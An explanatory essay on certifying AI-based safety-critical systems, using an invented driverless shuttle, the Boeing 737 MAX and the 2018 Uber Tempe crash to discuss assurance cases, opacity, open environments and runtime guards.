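# Assuring opaque, new AI-based systems that do critical work in open environments

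## How critical systems are certified and what an assurance case is

Assurance is the work of justifying, with reasons that other people can check, the belief that a system will cause serious harm very rarely or never. Regulators ask for it where a failure can kill people or cause great loss, as in airliner flight controls, nuclear shutdown equipment, railway signals and some medical devices. Engineers have refined its methods since the 1960s on systems with written designs that people can read. Systems based on artificial intelligence (AI) now do equally critical work, such as driving taxis through cities, but those methods suit them poorly. Their behaviour comes largely from training on data, and their developers cannot fully explain it. Many of them also work in an open environment, where conditions change over time and nobody can list every possible situation in advance. Engineers disagree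 about what could justify confidence in such systems, but all sides use the vocabulary of the older practice.

Dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably rely on a system. It covers safety, reliability, availability and security. Certification is a regulator's formal decision to let a system into service. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated environment. When the claim concerns safety, engineers also call it a safety case.

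An invented driverless shuttle bus, running between a town's railway station and its hospital, illustrates these terms. Its maker claims that it strikes a pedestrian at most once in ten million operating hours. One bus operating 4,000 hours a year would take 2,500 years to reach that total, and a fleet of a thousand would take two and a half years. In the first version of the example, the maker uses only conventional engineering. Two laser scanners measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and a program that people wrote and can read applies the brakes when anything comes too near.

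### Faults, errors and failures

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the standard definitions of failure, fault and error. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a broken component or a mistake in the design. An error is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system that comes between the fault and the failure. On the shuttle, a cracked scanner lens is a fault, a stored reading of "road clear" when somebody is standing in the road is an error, and driving on towards that person is a failure.

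The distinction is useful because a system can often catch an error before it turns into a failure. In Bloomfield and Rushby's model, a system is always in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. Fault avoidance aims to keep the system in the OK state through rigorous design and checking. Fault tolerance returns it from error to OK without loss of service, as when the shuttle's program compares its two scanners, discards an impossible reading and drives on. If that does not work, the remaining strategy is to manage the failure and recover from it. When a failed train comes to a halt, that is a safe failure, and staff take the train out of service for repair. A crash is an unsafe failure that can kill people, and recovering from it may require revising the signalling system.

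Designers combine these strategies according to what the system allows. A train or a shuttle can usually stop safely, but an airliner in flight has no such simple safe state. Conventional computer control of critical systems relies first on fault avoidance, uses fault tolerance mainly against hardware breakdowns, and uses recovery only as a last resort.

### Eight steps from environment to assurance case

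To avoid faults, engineers need a disciplined way to decide what the system must do and check that it does it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reduces the conventional process to eight steps. For the shuttle, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The engineers describe the environment: the route, the road surface, the weather, the people who walk there, and the sensors with their failure modes and frequencies. For a vehicle, much of this goes into the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, speed and time in which the system is meant to work.
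2. They write the system requirements. These state what the bus must do, in terms of its effects on the environment, and leave open how it will do it.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. One method, HAZOP, applies guidewords to each output: what might happen if this command is late, wrong or absent? A late brake command is one hazard for the shuttle, and a child who steps out from behind a parked van is another.
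4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system's behaviour, set tolerable failure rates and demand defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. One requirement might be full braking whenever anything comes within ten metres of the front of the bus.
5. They validate those requirements, that is, they ask whether a bus that met them would really be safe. At 20 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the bus needs just under seven metres to stop. Ten metres is therefore enough for a person standing in the road and useless for a child who steps out at four. The engineers add a rule that the bus slows to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, where it can stop in just over two metres. Then they return to the hazard analysis, because remedies bring hazards of their own: an impatient driver behind may now overtake.
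6. They write the system specification, which sets out how the bus will do its work, with which scanners, computers and program logic.
7. They build the bus and verify it, showing that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. They must also show that anything extra in the product, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm.
8. They assemble the assurance case, on which somebody can decide whether the bus may carry passengers.

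Verification checks a specification against the requirements, or a program against its specification, and in principle engineers can do this with perfect accuracy. Validation checks the requirements against the world, and no procedure guarantees that the engineers have thought of everything relevant.

### How severity sets the tolerable failure rate

The safety requirements must include a numerical limit on the probability of a failure, which depends on how severe the failure would be. For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and allows each a different average probability per flight hour. The current scale is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

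| Class | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

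The last figure, one in a billion flight hours, came from a chain of rough estimates, which the FAA recounts. In the 1960s the British authority certifying Concorde put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours. It estimated that system design hazards caused a tenth of such accidents, which left one in ten million for all the systems together. It later assumed that those systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The shuttle's claim of one strike in ten million hours matches the allowance for all of Concorde's systems together.

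Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same order of magnitude in a different way. Under the rule, nobody should expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur during the operational life of an aircraft type, which for a modern type is 100 million to a billion flights of about ninety minutes each. No feasible amount of testing could demonstrate such a low failure rate by itself, which is why much of the confidence has to come from understanding the design.

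The FAA, too, requires more than meeting the numerical target. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

How much risk people will tolerate is also a social question. Cars kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, a little over ten for every billion miles. A driverless car with one death per billion miles would be about ten times safer. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about three deaths per hundred million hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby round up to ten. They doubt that the public would accept this rate, and they quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's road toll, would be a disaster. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human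 drivers would put cars in the same safety range as airliners, or make them safer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods used are rather elementary, mainly code review, testing and static analysis (inspecting a program without running it). They attribute all the failures that have occurred to the validation of requirements, which may in turn involve the steps before it, and give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

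Boeing gave this aircraft an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large. MCAS read this angle from a single sensor. In Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, it acted on faulty sensor data and repeatedly forced the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) reported.

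The hazard assessment had classed the relevant malfunction as Major, on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly and quickly. Boeing had followed FAA guidance that they would react within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Indonesian crew took longer. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong and did not fit the class Major. The class mattered because, on the FAA's scale, a Major failure condition is allowed to be ten thousand times more frequent than a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe does not apply to a failure classed as less severe.

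Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the United States then examined how the aircraft had passed certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), helps explain why nobody corrected the assumption. Boeing first designed MCAS as a fairly mild function for high-speed turns. It later made MCAS act much more aggressively at low speed, but did not consistently update the hazard assessment to match. The documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function, and its design reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without enough checking.

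Recovery after the first crash also went wrong. Nine days later, the FAA ordered a flight manual procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the stabiliser is the movable tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch). The procedure again relied on the crew to contain the malfunction. The second aircraft crashed four months later, and the FAA grounded the fleet in the United States three days after that.

One aircraft gives only limited support to a claim about all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby speak from long experience and refer to "much data", but they present no survey of accidents. Their category of validation failure is also wide, since it may include a poor description of the environment, a missed hazard or the breakdown of an institution. Validation was not the only problem in the Indonesian accident, where investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Cranfield University's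 *Lion Air Flight 610*, these included missing entries in the aircraft's flight and maintenance log. Even so, engineers could have checked the MCAS program against its specification for years without discovering that real pilots, with several alarms sounding at once, would not react as the safety assessment assumed.

### Prescriptive standards and safety cases

In the letter that opens their findings, the Joint Authorities Technical Review experts told the FAA that compliance with every applicable regulation and standard "does not necessarily ensure safety", because rules cannot cover every scenario in a complex system. Their point concerns an old difference between two approaches to certification.

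Under a prescriptive standard, the rule-maker lists what the developer must do and produce, and an assessor checks that the developer has done it. This assumes that properly following the prescribed process yields a safe product. For familiar technology, decades of experience may support that assumption, and both the developer and the assessor know in advance what will count as enough. A safety case makes the developer responsible for explaining how safe the system is, under what conditions, and why anyone should believe it. Compliance with a standard can still be part of the evidence.

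The practice developed in Britain, where the nuclear industry was an early user. It spread to the offshore oil industry after the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory. Under British practice, developers must also show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so they may have to reduce risks further even after meeting a numerical target. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2010 asking makers of infusion pumps for safety cases.

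A written argument makes assumptions explicit, such as the one that 737 MAX pilots would react within three seconds, so that a reviewer can challenge them. It could have helped prevent the crashes only if someone had made that challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, because they worried about complacency in assurance cases.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

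An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state properties of the system or its environment. Evidence includes observations, measurements and experiments concerning the system, its development or its environment. The argument connects the evidence to the claims in steps. Each step justifies a parent claim with narrower subclaims or evidence, and together the steps support a single top claim.

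Real assurance cases are long, so engineers draw them as diagrams. Two notations are common, and either can express the same case. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that breaks it into smaller goals is a "strategy", and an item of evidence is a "solution". Other symbols record context and assumptions. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) keeps those plain names and uses one kind of symbol for each.

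Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a finished assurance case should support separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Safety is expressed as a failure rate, and confidence is the probability that the claim about that rate is true. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours expects to be wrong about such claims one time in twenty.

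For the conventionally engineered shuttle, a case with three levels might look like this:

- Top claim: within its ODD (the route from station to hospital, at most 20 km/h, no snow or fog), the shuttle strikes a pedestrian at most once in ten million operating hours.
  - Subclaim A: a bus that met the safety requirements would stay within that rate.
    - Evidence: the record of the hazard analysis, measurements of sight lines and walking speeds along the route, and braking trials on wet and dry roads.
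  - Subclaim B: the bus, as built, meets the safety requirements.
    - Evidence: a code review, a mathematical proof that the program commands full braking whenever a scanner detects an object within ten metres, test results, and failure records for the scanners and brakes.
  - Subclaim C: the bus stays within its ODD and in the condition that the engineers assessed.
    - Evidence: tests of the function that halts the service in snow or fog, and maintenance records.

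The main argument is that the top claim follows if A, B and C all hold. The maker must also justify the numbers. It might split the allowance of 10⁻⁷ strikes per hour equally, with 5 × 10⁻⁸ for people who step out too close for any brake to help and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for hardware breakdowns. Suppose each scanner fails once in 10,000 hours and an hourly self-test reveals a dead one. The chance that both fail within the same hour is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, which leaves 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the brakes and everything else. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if one splash of mud covered both lenses.

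The program gets no share of the allowance, because software does not wear out and either contains a fault that suppresses braking or does not. The engineers can instead offer confidence that no such fault exists, and the maker can hardly be more confident in the top claim than in the absence of such a fault.

Subclaim A is the weak point even in this simple case. No street survey can observe an event that should happen once in twenty million hours, so the maker has to reason from sight lines, speeds and the habits of pedestrians, and may have missed something. Subclaim B is much better supported, because the engineers can read the whole program and the scanners only have to measure distance, not recognise pedestrians. However, this simple design also makes the bus brake for every drifting carrier bag and wait indefinitely behind a badly parked van.

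## Why opaque, new technology in an open environment is hard to certify

In the second version of the example, the top claim stays the same, but the maker wants a shuttle that drives through a drifting carrier bag and steers round a parked van. The shuttle has to tell a bag from a toddler, and engineers do not know how to write a rule that does this reliably from camera images. So the maker adds cameras and a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design. The component turns images and scanner readings into a list of the people, vehicles and other objects around the shuttle. A conventional program then uses the list to determine when to brake.

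The new component is opaque, meaning its developers cannot explain its behaviour well enough to predict it in all cases. The technology is also new, with only a short record of failures to learn from. The bus still works in an open environment, as the first version did. Each of these three difficulties damages a different part of the eight-step process that leads from the environment to the assurance case, though people often attribute them all to "AI".

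### Opacity and verification

For the first bus, the engineers could prove that the program commands full braking whenever a scanner detects an object within ten metres. The proof covers every possible scanner reading, including those that never occurred in testing. Verification needs this kind of coverage because it has to show that a property holds in all circumstances.

Engineers have very little to reason from when a component is learned. Training adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs fit the training examples. A network often has millions or billions of weights, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) puts the upper end at trillions. Engineers can print out every weight, but the weights do not correspond to steps in an argument. Developers hope that a component that handles the training examples correctly will also handle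 similar cases correctly, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no strong method guarantees this. Researchers have begun to match clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this is still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

Testing cannot make up the difference. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best prediction is that it has roughly even odds of running that long again. The shuttle's maker would need ten million hours without a strike to have even odds of another ten million. For an aircraft function limited to one failure in a billion hours, the same reasoning would require about 115,000 years of testing. Engineers can normally avoid such long tests because they know the design, but they lack that knowledge of an opaque component.

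Opacity also makes it hard to check that parts of the product that serve no requirement do no harm. Engineers can find and examine the unused part of a software library, but they cannot identify which weights in a neural network serve no requirement.

### Novelty, hazard analysis and standards

Hazard analysis relies heavily on experience of past failures. HAZOP's guidewords work for a brake command because engineers have already seen brake commands that were late, wrong or absent. For a component that recognises pedestrians, a useful list of guidewords might have to include "keeps changing its answer", but analysts can't look for that failure until someone has thought of it.

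Records of accidents by human drivers offer limited help in certifying automated vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby mention American data on 5.9 million such accidents, sorted into 37 categories, but warn that automated vehicles may fail in other ways. The City of San Francisco, for example, has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. Accident statistics can miss this hazard because a taxi can block a crew without hitting anything.

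Where experience is lacking, engineers turn to prototypes and simulation. These experiments are often massive and still incomplete. The car industry's standard for this work is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a sensor's range is too short or a learned component misinterprets a scene. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) note that the standard does not specify how manufacturers should set a numerical limit on the dangerous conditions that may remain undiscovered when a vehicle enters service.

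An assessor who wants to follow a prescriptive standard faces a similar problem, because such a standard would have to rest on long experience with learned components, which nobody has yet. New standards appear frequently, but they differ even in what they cover. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system so broadly that, as Nolte and colleagues observe, a sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could qualify. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers only models that human knowledge does not completely define. It also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole vehicle already exist, and it gives no specific method for deriving a learned component's requirements from them.

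### The open environment and incomplete requirements

The first four steps of the process, and the validation that follows, depend on a description of the system's environment. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded that open environments make every element of assurance harder, from specification to certification. Such environments change, sometimes abruptly, and may contain people who want the system to fail.

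ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a situation that exposes a weakness in the system. Low sun that dazzles a camera is a known triggering condition, and the shuttle's maker can add a sensor or exclude those hours from the ODD. Others stay unknown until the shuttle encounters them. Burton and McDermid expect many of these to be complex combinations of circumstances inside and outside the vehicle that are difficult or impossible to predict. For example, the shuttle might cope with a wet road, a dark coat or a camera still adjusting to the shade of a bridge, but not with all three at once.

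Burton and McDermid divide the resulting uncertainty into three kinds, according to where it enters:

- Specification uncertainty concerns what the system ought to do. The shuttle's engineers may not know how much room to leave a man who stands at the kerb with his back to the road.
- Technical uncertainty concerns how the system will perform. The learned component may react unpredictably to a costume it has never met, or differently to two nearly identical images.
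- Assurance uncertainty concerns the argument itself, such as whether the evidence is strong enough and whether it will still be valid next year.

They also distinguish uncertainty that engineers can express as a probability from complete ignorance of something relevant. The maker can estimate how many days of fog the town will have, but not the probability of a kind of event that its model of the town leaves out.

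A change in the environment can make a safety claim false even when the maker knows all the situations the shuttle will meet. Suppose the shuttle strikes pedestrians at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour in normal traffic and 10⁻⁵ per hour beside the weekly street market. If it spends 0.5 per cent of its hours beside the market, its average rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the claim of 10⁻⁷ holds. If the town then extends the market and the share rises to 2 per cent, the average becomes about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the claim is false, although the shuttle itself has not changed. Burton and McDermid conclude that a single figure for accidents over time is much less useful in such environments, and that past data are an unreliable guide to future risk.

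### The specification gap and training data

Systems are verified against requirements, and Topcu and colleagues identify the lack of unambiguous requirements as a significant bottleneck. Some requirements are missing because too little is known about the environment, and the rest because people have never stated what they expect. For example, the town expects its bus to behave considerately, and a good human driver slows down when a ball rolls out between two parked cars without needing a written rule to do so.

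Burton and McDermid call the difference between a system's intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap. They trace it to three causes: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. To illustrate the third cause, the specification of a bus with a human driver can leave out most of what driving involves, because the driver supplies it. A driverless bus may lack whatever its engineers fail to specify.

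The gap is wider for some tasks than for others. A function that reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver has a fairly clear task, and Burton and McDermid consider it inherently easier to assure than pedestrian recognition for automated city driving.

Training data replace the part of the specification that nobody can write. Instead of defining "pedestrian", the maker collects images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and the component learns from those images what to classify as a pedestrian. If the images include no one in a wheelchair, a reviewer who reads the requirements will find nothing to correct. To judge whether the images are complete, the maker would need a complete model of the streets, which is impossible in an open environment.

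Several groups propose writing requirements and identifying hazards as usual, then assembling training data that cover all of both. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this requires vast amounts of data. They also do not accept that the data are high quality when another AI system has labelled them, as is often the case.

Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a gap in a specification can lead to a requirement on training data. An automated vehicle passes a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The analysis finds that the specification omitted hidden areas where people might be standing. If learned models do the perceiving and deciding, one possible remedy is to require that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

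The conventional shuttle handled the same hazard with a rule to slow to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles. A reviewer can judge whether that rule is good enough by comparing it with the stopping distance. For the component that learns from data, a reviewer can check that the data set contains labelled hidden areas, but this does not show what the component has learned from them.

### The Uber collision of March 2018

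On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and a human operator sat at the wheel to intervene in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

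The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was to follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

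| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
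| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The woman was walking across the road from left to right the whole time, but the software never predicted this. Each time it gave her a new label, it discarded the earlier positions that would have revealed her sideways movement. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software assigned her the goal that went with that label, which was to travel along the road.

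The car could still have stopped if it had started braking when the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the collision. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, with a gradual build-up, and within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer right around what it treated as a stationary object. The woman was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber's limit allowed. The software then held back its braking for one second without warning the operator, a delay Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle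 slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it struck her.

The labels are the clearest example of opacity. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists each label and the rule that followed from it, but does not explain why the sensor data for one woman produced "vehicle" at one moment and "bicycle" at another. Uber's method of combining sensor data made this worse. Bloomfield and Rushby call it particularly poor and say better methods are now in use, though nobody knows how to assure those either. The one-second delay also reflects a lack of trust in the labels. A developer who cannot tell true alarms from false ones must choose between needless emergency stops and late ones.

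The system lost the earlier positions for a more ordinary reason, a written rule that any reviewer could have read. The rule did little harm while an object's label stayed the same, but it was dangerous when the label kept changing. To notice the danger, someone had to ask how a rapidly changing label would affect the prediction, and Uber's accident history gave them no reason to ask. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's fleet in self-driving mode. Another vehicle struck the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car did not strike a person in any of them. The technology was also new to regulators. The United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and Arizona had no process for reviewing applications to test them.

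The open environment explains little of why the system had no goal for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had met such pedestrians and been trained to expect them. NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk. In ISO 21448's terms, this was a known triggering condition that the designers had left out. A person on foot at night with a bicycle beside her is a better example of an unlisted situation, because she fits none of the four labels neatly.

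Software was not the only factor in the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, on which she had been streaming a television show. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

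Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. It replayed the sensor data through the new version and reported that the car would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, after its engineers had studied the crash for months. The result indicates that they had dealt with one known condition, but gives no estimate of how many unknown ones remained.

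### Whether AI or the environment is the main obstacle

Two of Uber's mistakes, the rule that dropped earlier positions and the missing goal, lay in parts of the design that people could read. This is consistent with the argument of Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and firms including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, that many supposed AI problems come from the open environment and would affect any automated driving system. They accept that opacity, abrupt reactions to small changes in the input, and questions about data sets are specific to AI. But a conventional program on the same street would need an equally careful description of what it might meet. Its developers would also have to decide what safe behaviour is and turn a target for the whole vehicle into pass criteria for its parts. In the parked-car case, the hidden areas were missing from the specification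 before anyone chose between a learned component and a hand-written one.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, says that machine learning "breaks the Vee", a diagram of conventional development in which each stage of design has a matching stage of checking. Disciplined work of this kind gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system before final tests begin, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Nolte and colleagues reply that an open environment weakens the expectation too, whatever technology is inside the vehicle. They make this argument in a position paper whose one case study is hypothetical.

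Bloomfield and Rushby emphasise opacity more than the environment. They consider fault avoidance infeasible for AI at present because nobody has the necessary understanding of the components. They also say that assumptions about the environment are often the most fault-prone part of the whole engineering effort. In their account of aviation, accidents result from poor requirements and none from faulty verification. This is consistent with their emphasis on opacity, because verification works in aviation and leaves requirements as the source of accidents. The maker of a system with a learned component still faces incomplete requirements and can no longer count on verification either.

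We can compare the two positions by removing one difficulty at a time. Without opacity, the shuttle is the conventional bus again, and the claim about the street remains its weak point. The town could remove the open environment by giving the bus a separate, isolated track, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. They note that such a bus would not need sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings, so most of the opacity would disappear too. In this sense the environment is the deeper cause, because it is the reason for using a learned component, but an isolated track is little help to a town that wants its bus on ordinary streets.

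If Nolte and colleagues are right, certifiers should make the same basic demands of every automated driving system, whether or not it uses machine learning. They would examine how the maker defined the operational design domain (ODD) and the required behaviour, and derive the checks on learned components from those definitions. Approval would depend on monitoring the system in service, and the operator would have to be ready to withdraw the whole fleet if an assumption proved false. Most of this work would still be necessary even after a breakthrough in explaining neural networks.

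If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, even a perfect specification would not be enough. With a complete list of every situation the bus will ever meet, the shuttle's maker still could not show that the component recognises the pedestrian in each one. For a claim as demanding as one strike in ten million hours, this is a more serious problem than an incomplete specification, because better requirements do not help show that the component meets them. Uber's engineers could correct a written rule once they noticed it, but a new version of a learned component raises the same question as the old one. A certifier could then accept only the modest failure rates that testing can support, or give the learned component little or no credit and look for protection elsewhere in the bus.

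## The view that trust should rest on the parts around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can show a learned component to be right in all circumstances, so they rely on the other parts of the system for protection. They call this approach the dependability perspective. Its main device is the guard, a separate component that checks another component's behaviour during operation and steps in when the system is about to break a safety limit.

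The argument for guards is that a guard has to check only the shuttle's current situation, while verification before release has to cover every situation the shuttle could ever meet. For example, engineers can write a short program that compares the planned path with the measured position of a wall many times a second, and verify it in the ordinary way. A proof about the guard also remains valid after the learned component is retrained, as long as the proof doesn't depend on what that component will do.

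Before this idea was applied to AI, engineers had developed very similar methods for using purchased software in critical systems when they could not inspect how the supplier had made it.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their dependability perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which assurance of the learned component itself rests on careful training, analysis, testing or built-in restrictions. The two perspectives are the ends of a spectrum, and a system's place on it depends on how much its assurance case relies on the learned component. If the case doesn't rely on the component at all, the top claim must hold even if the component issues the worst possible command at any moment. At the other end, the case treats the component like any other verified part. A shuttle maker near the dependability end might claim only that the learned component endangers a pedestrian less than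 once in 10,000 hours. The guard would then have to reduce the risk by the remaining factor of a thousand.

Bloomfield and Rushby complain that work from the trustworthiness perspective often fails to assess realistically how much harm a system could do and how much confidence in it is therefore needed. They still see merit in both perspectives, partly because many guards need AI themselves.

### How a guard checks a decision

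Any system that acts effectively on the world needs a model of the part it acts on. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this model into a local model, which represents what is where at the moment, and a domain model, which represents how those things behave. The shuttle's local model lists the kerbs, vehicles and people around it, with their positions and speeds. Its domain model includes braking distance, tyre grip and how fast people walk. A perception subsystem builds the local model from sensor data, and an action subsystem uses both models to decide what to do. Either subsystem may contain learned components.

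A guard on the action subsystem repeats the same few steps for as long as the bus is running:

1. The action subsystem proposes a command, such as carrying on at 20 km/h.
2. The guard takes a local model and projects the result of that command a short way ahead, using a domain model that people wrote.
3. It compares the projection with a safety limit, such as always being able to stop a metre short of anything in the way.
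4. If the limit holds, the command goes through. Otherwise the guard substitutes a fallback action, in this case full braking.

Suppose the guard checks ten times a second and a person is standing nine metres ahead of the bus. At 20 km/h the bus travels 0.56 metres between checks and needs 6.8 metres to stop. To leave a one-metre margin, the guard must brake before the gap falls below 7.8 metres. It lets the AI's command through at 9.0 metres and again at 8.4. At 7.9 metres, the gap would fall below 7.8 before the next check, so the guard brakes and the bus stops about a metre short of the person.

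Engineers call this runtime verification. Bloomfield and Rushby cite ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 industry guideline that endorses it for keeping unmanned aircraft with complex functions within safe flight bounds. They add that the assurance case has to cover the fallback as well as the check. Braking is a reasonable fallback for a bus at 20 km/h, but an aircraft's guard has to hand over to something else that can fly the aircraft.

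### Guards that need no AI and guards that do

A geofence shows the approach at its best. An AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace. A conventional navigation system supplies the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. These systems use only the drone's position and the airspace boundary, and they have no machine-learned parts, so engineers can assure them fully however the AI flies. Many robots can work inside similar "virtual cages".

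A car among pedestrians is harder to guard because the safety limit depends on where other people are. The guard can be a conventional program that calculates braking distances from a list of pedestrians. But if that list comes from the learned perception component and leaves somebody out, the guard will approve a command to drive straight at that person, even if its own program has no errors.

Several published safety functions for driverless cars have this weakness. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is designed to stop a car from creating unsafe situations, and REDriver checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such functions rely on the same local model as the system they are checking. A guard with its own perception would be better protected and could use a simpler model. The main system has to identify cyclists and detect where pedestrians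 are looking, but the guard could put a generous box around every object without identifying any of them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that credible assurance for the simpler model is difficult to provide, although it seems natural to trust it more.

A guard could also check whether the system is in a situation unlike those it was trained on. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes a "dependability cage" with two monitors for an automated vehicle. The first checks that the vehicle behaves safely, assuming that its requirements cover the situation. Engineers have tried this monitor on a prototype motorway pilot with data from German roads. The second checks that assumption by comparing the current sensor data with the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and tends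 to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

Rausch and colleagues trained their version of the monitor on seven of the ten handwritten digits, then showed it the other three and some letters. Their best design flagged all the new images. This is an encouraging laboratory result, but a street can be unfamiliar in far more ways than a set of digits can. The monitor is also a learned component, so somebody would have to assure it too.

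In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby hope to make perception itself easier to check. They suggest that a system should infer objects from sensor data, as most do now, and also use a local model to predict what the sensors should report next. If a car ahead has been visible for some time and suddenly vanishes, the prediction fails. A slower reasoning process then looks for an explanation, such as a white truck that the cameras cannot distinguish from the clouds, and the car can take precautions before it detects the truck. The prediction errors also give a running measure of the model's accuracy. Even so, the learned parts would justify only modest confidence.

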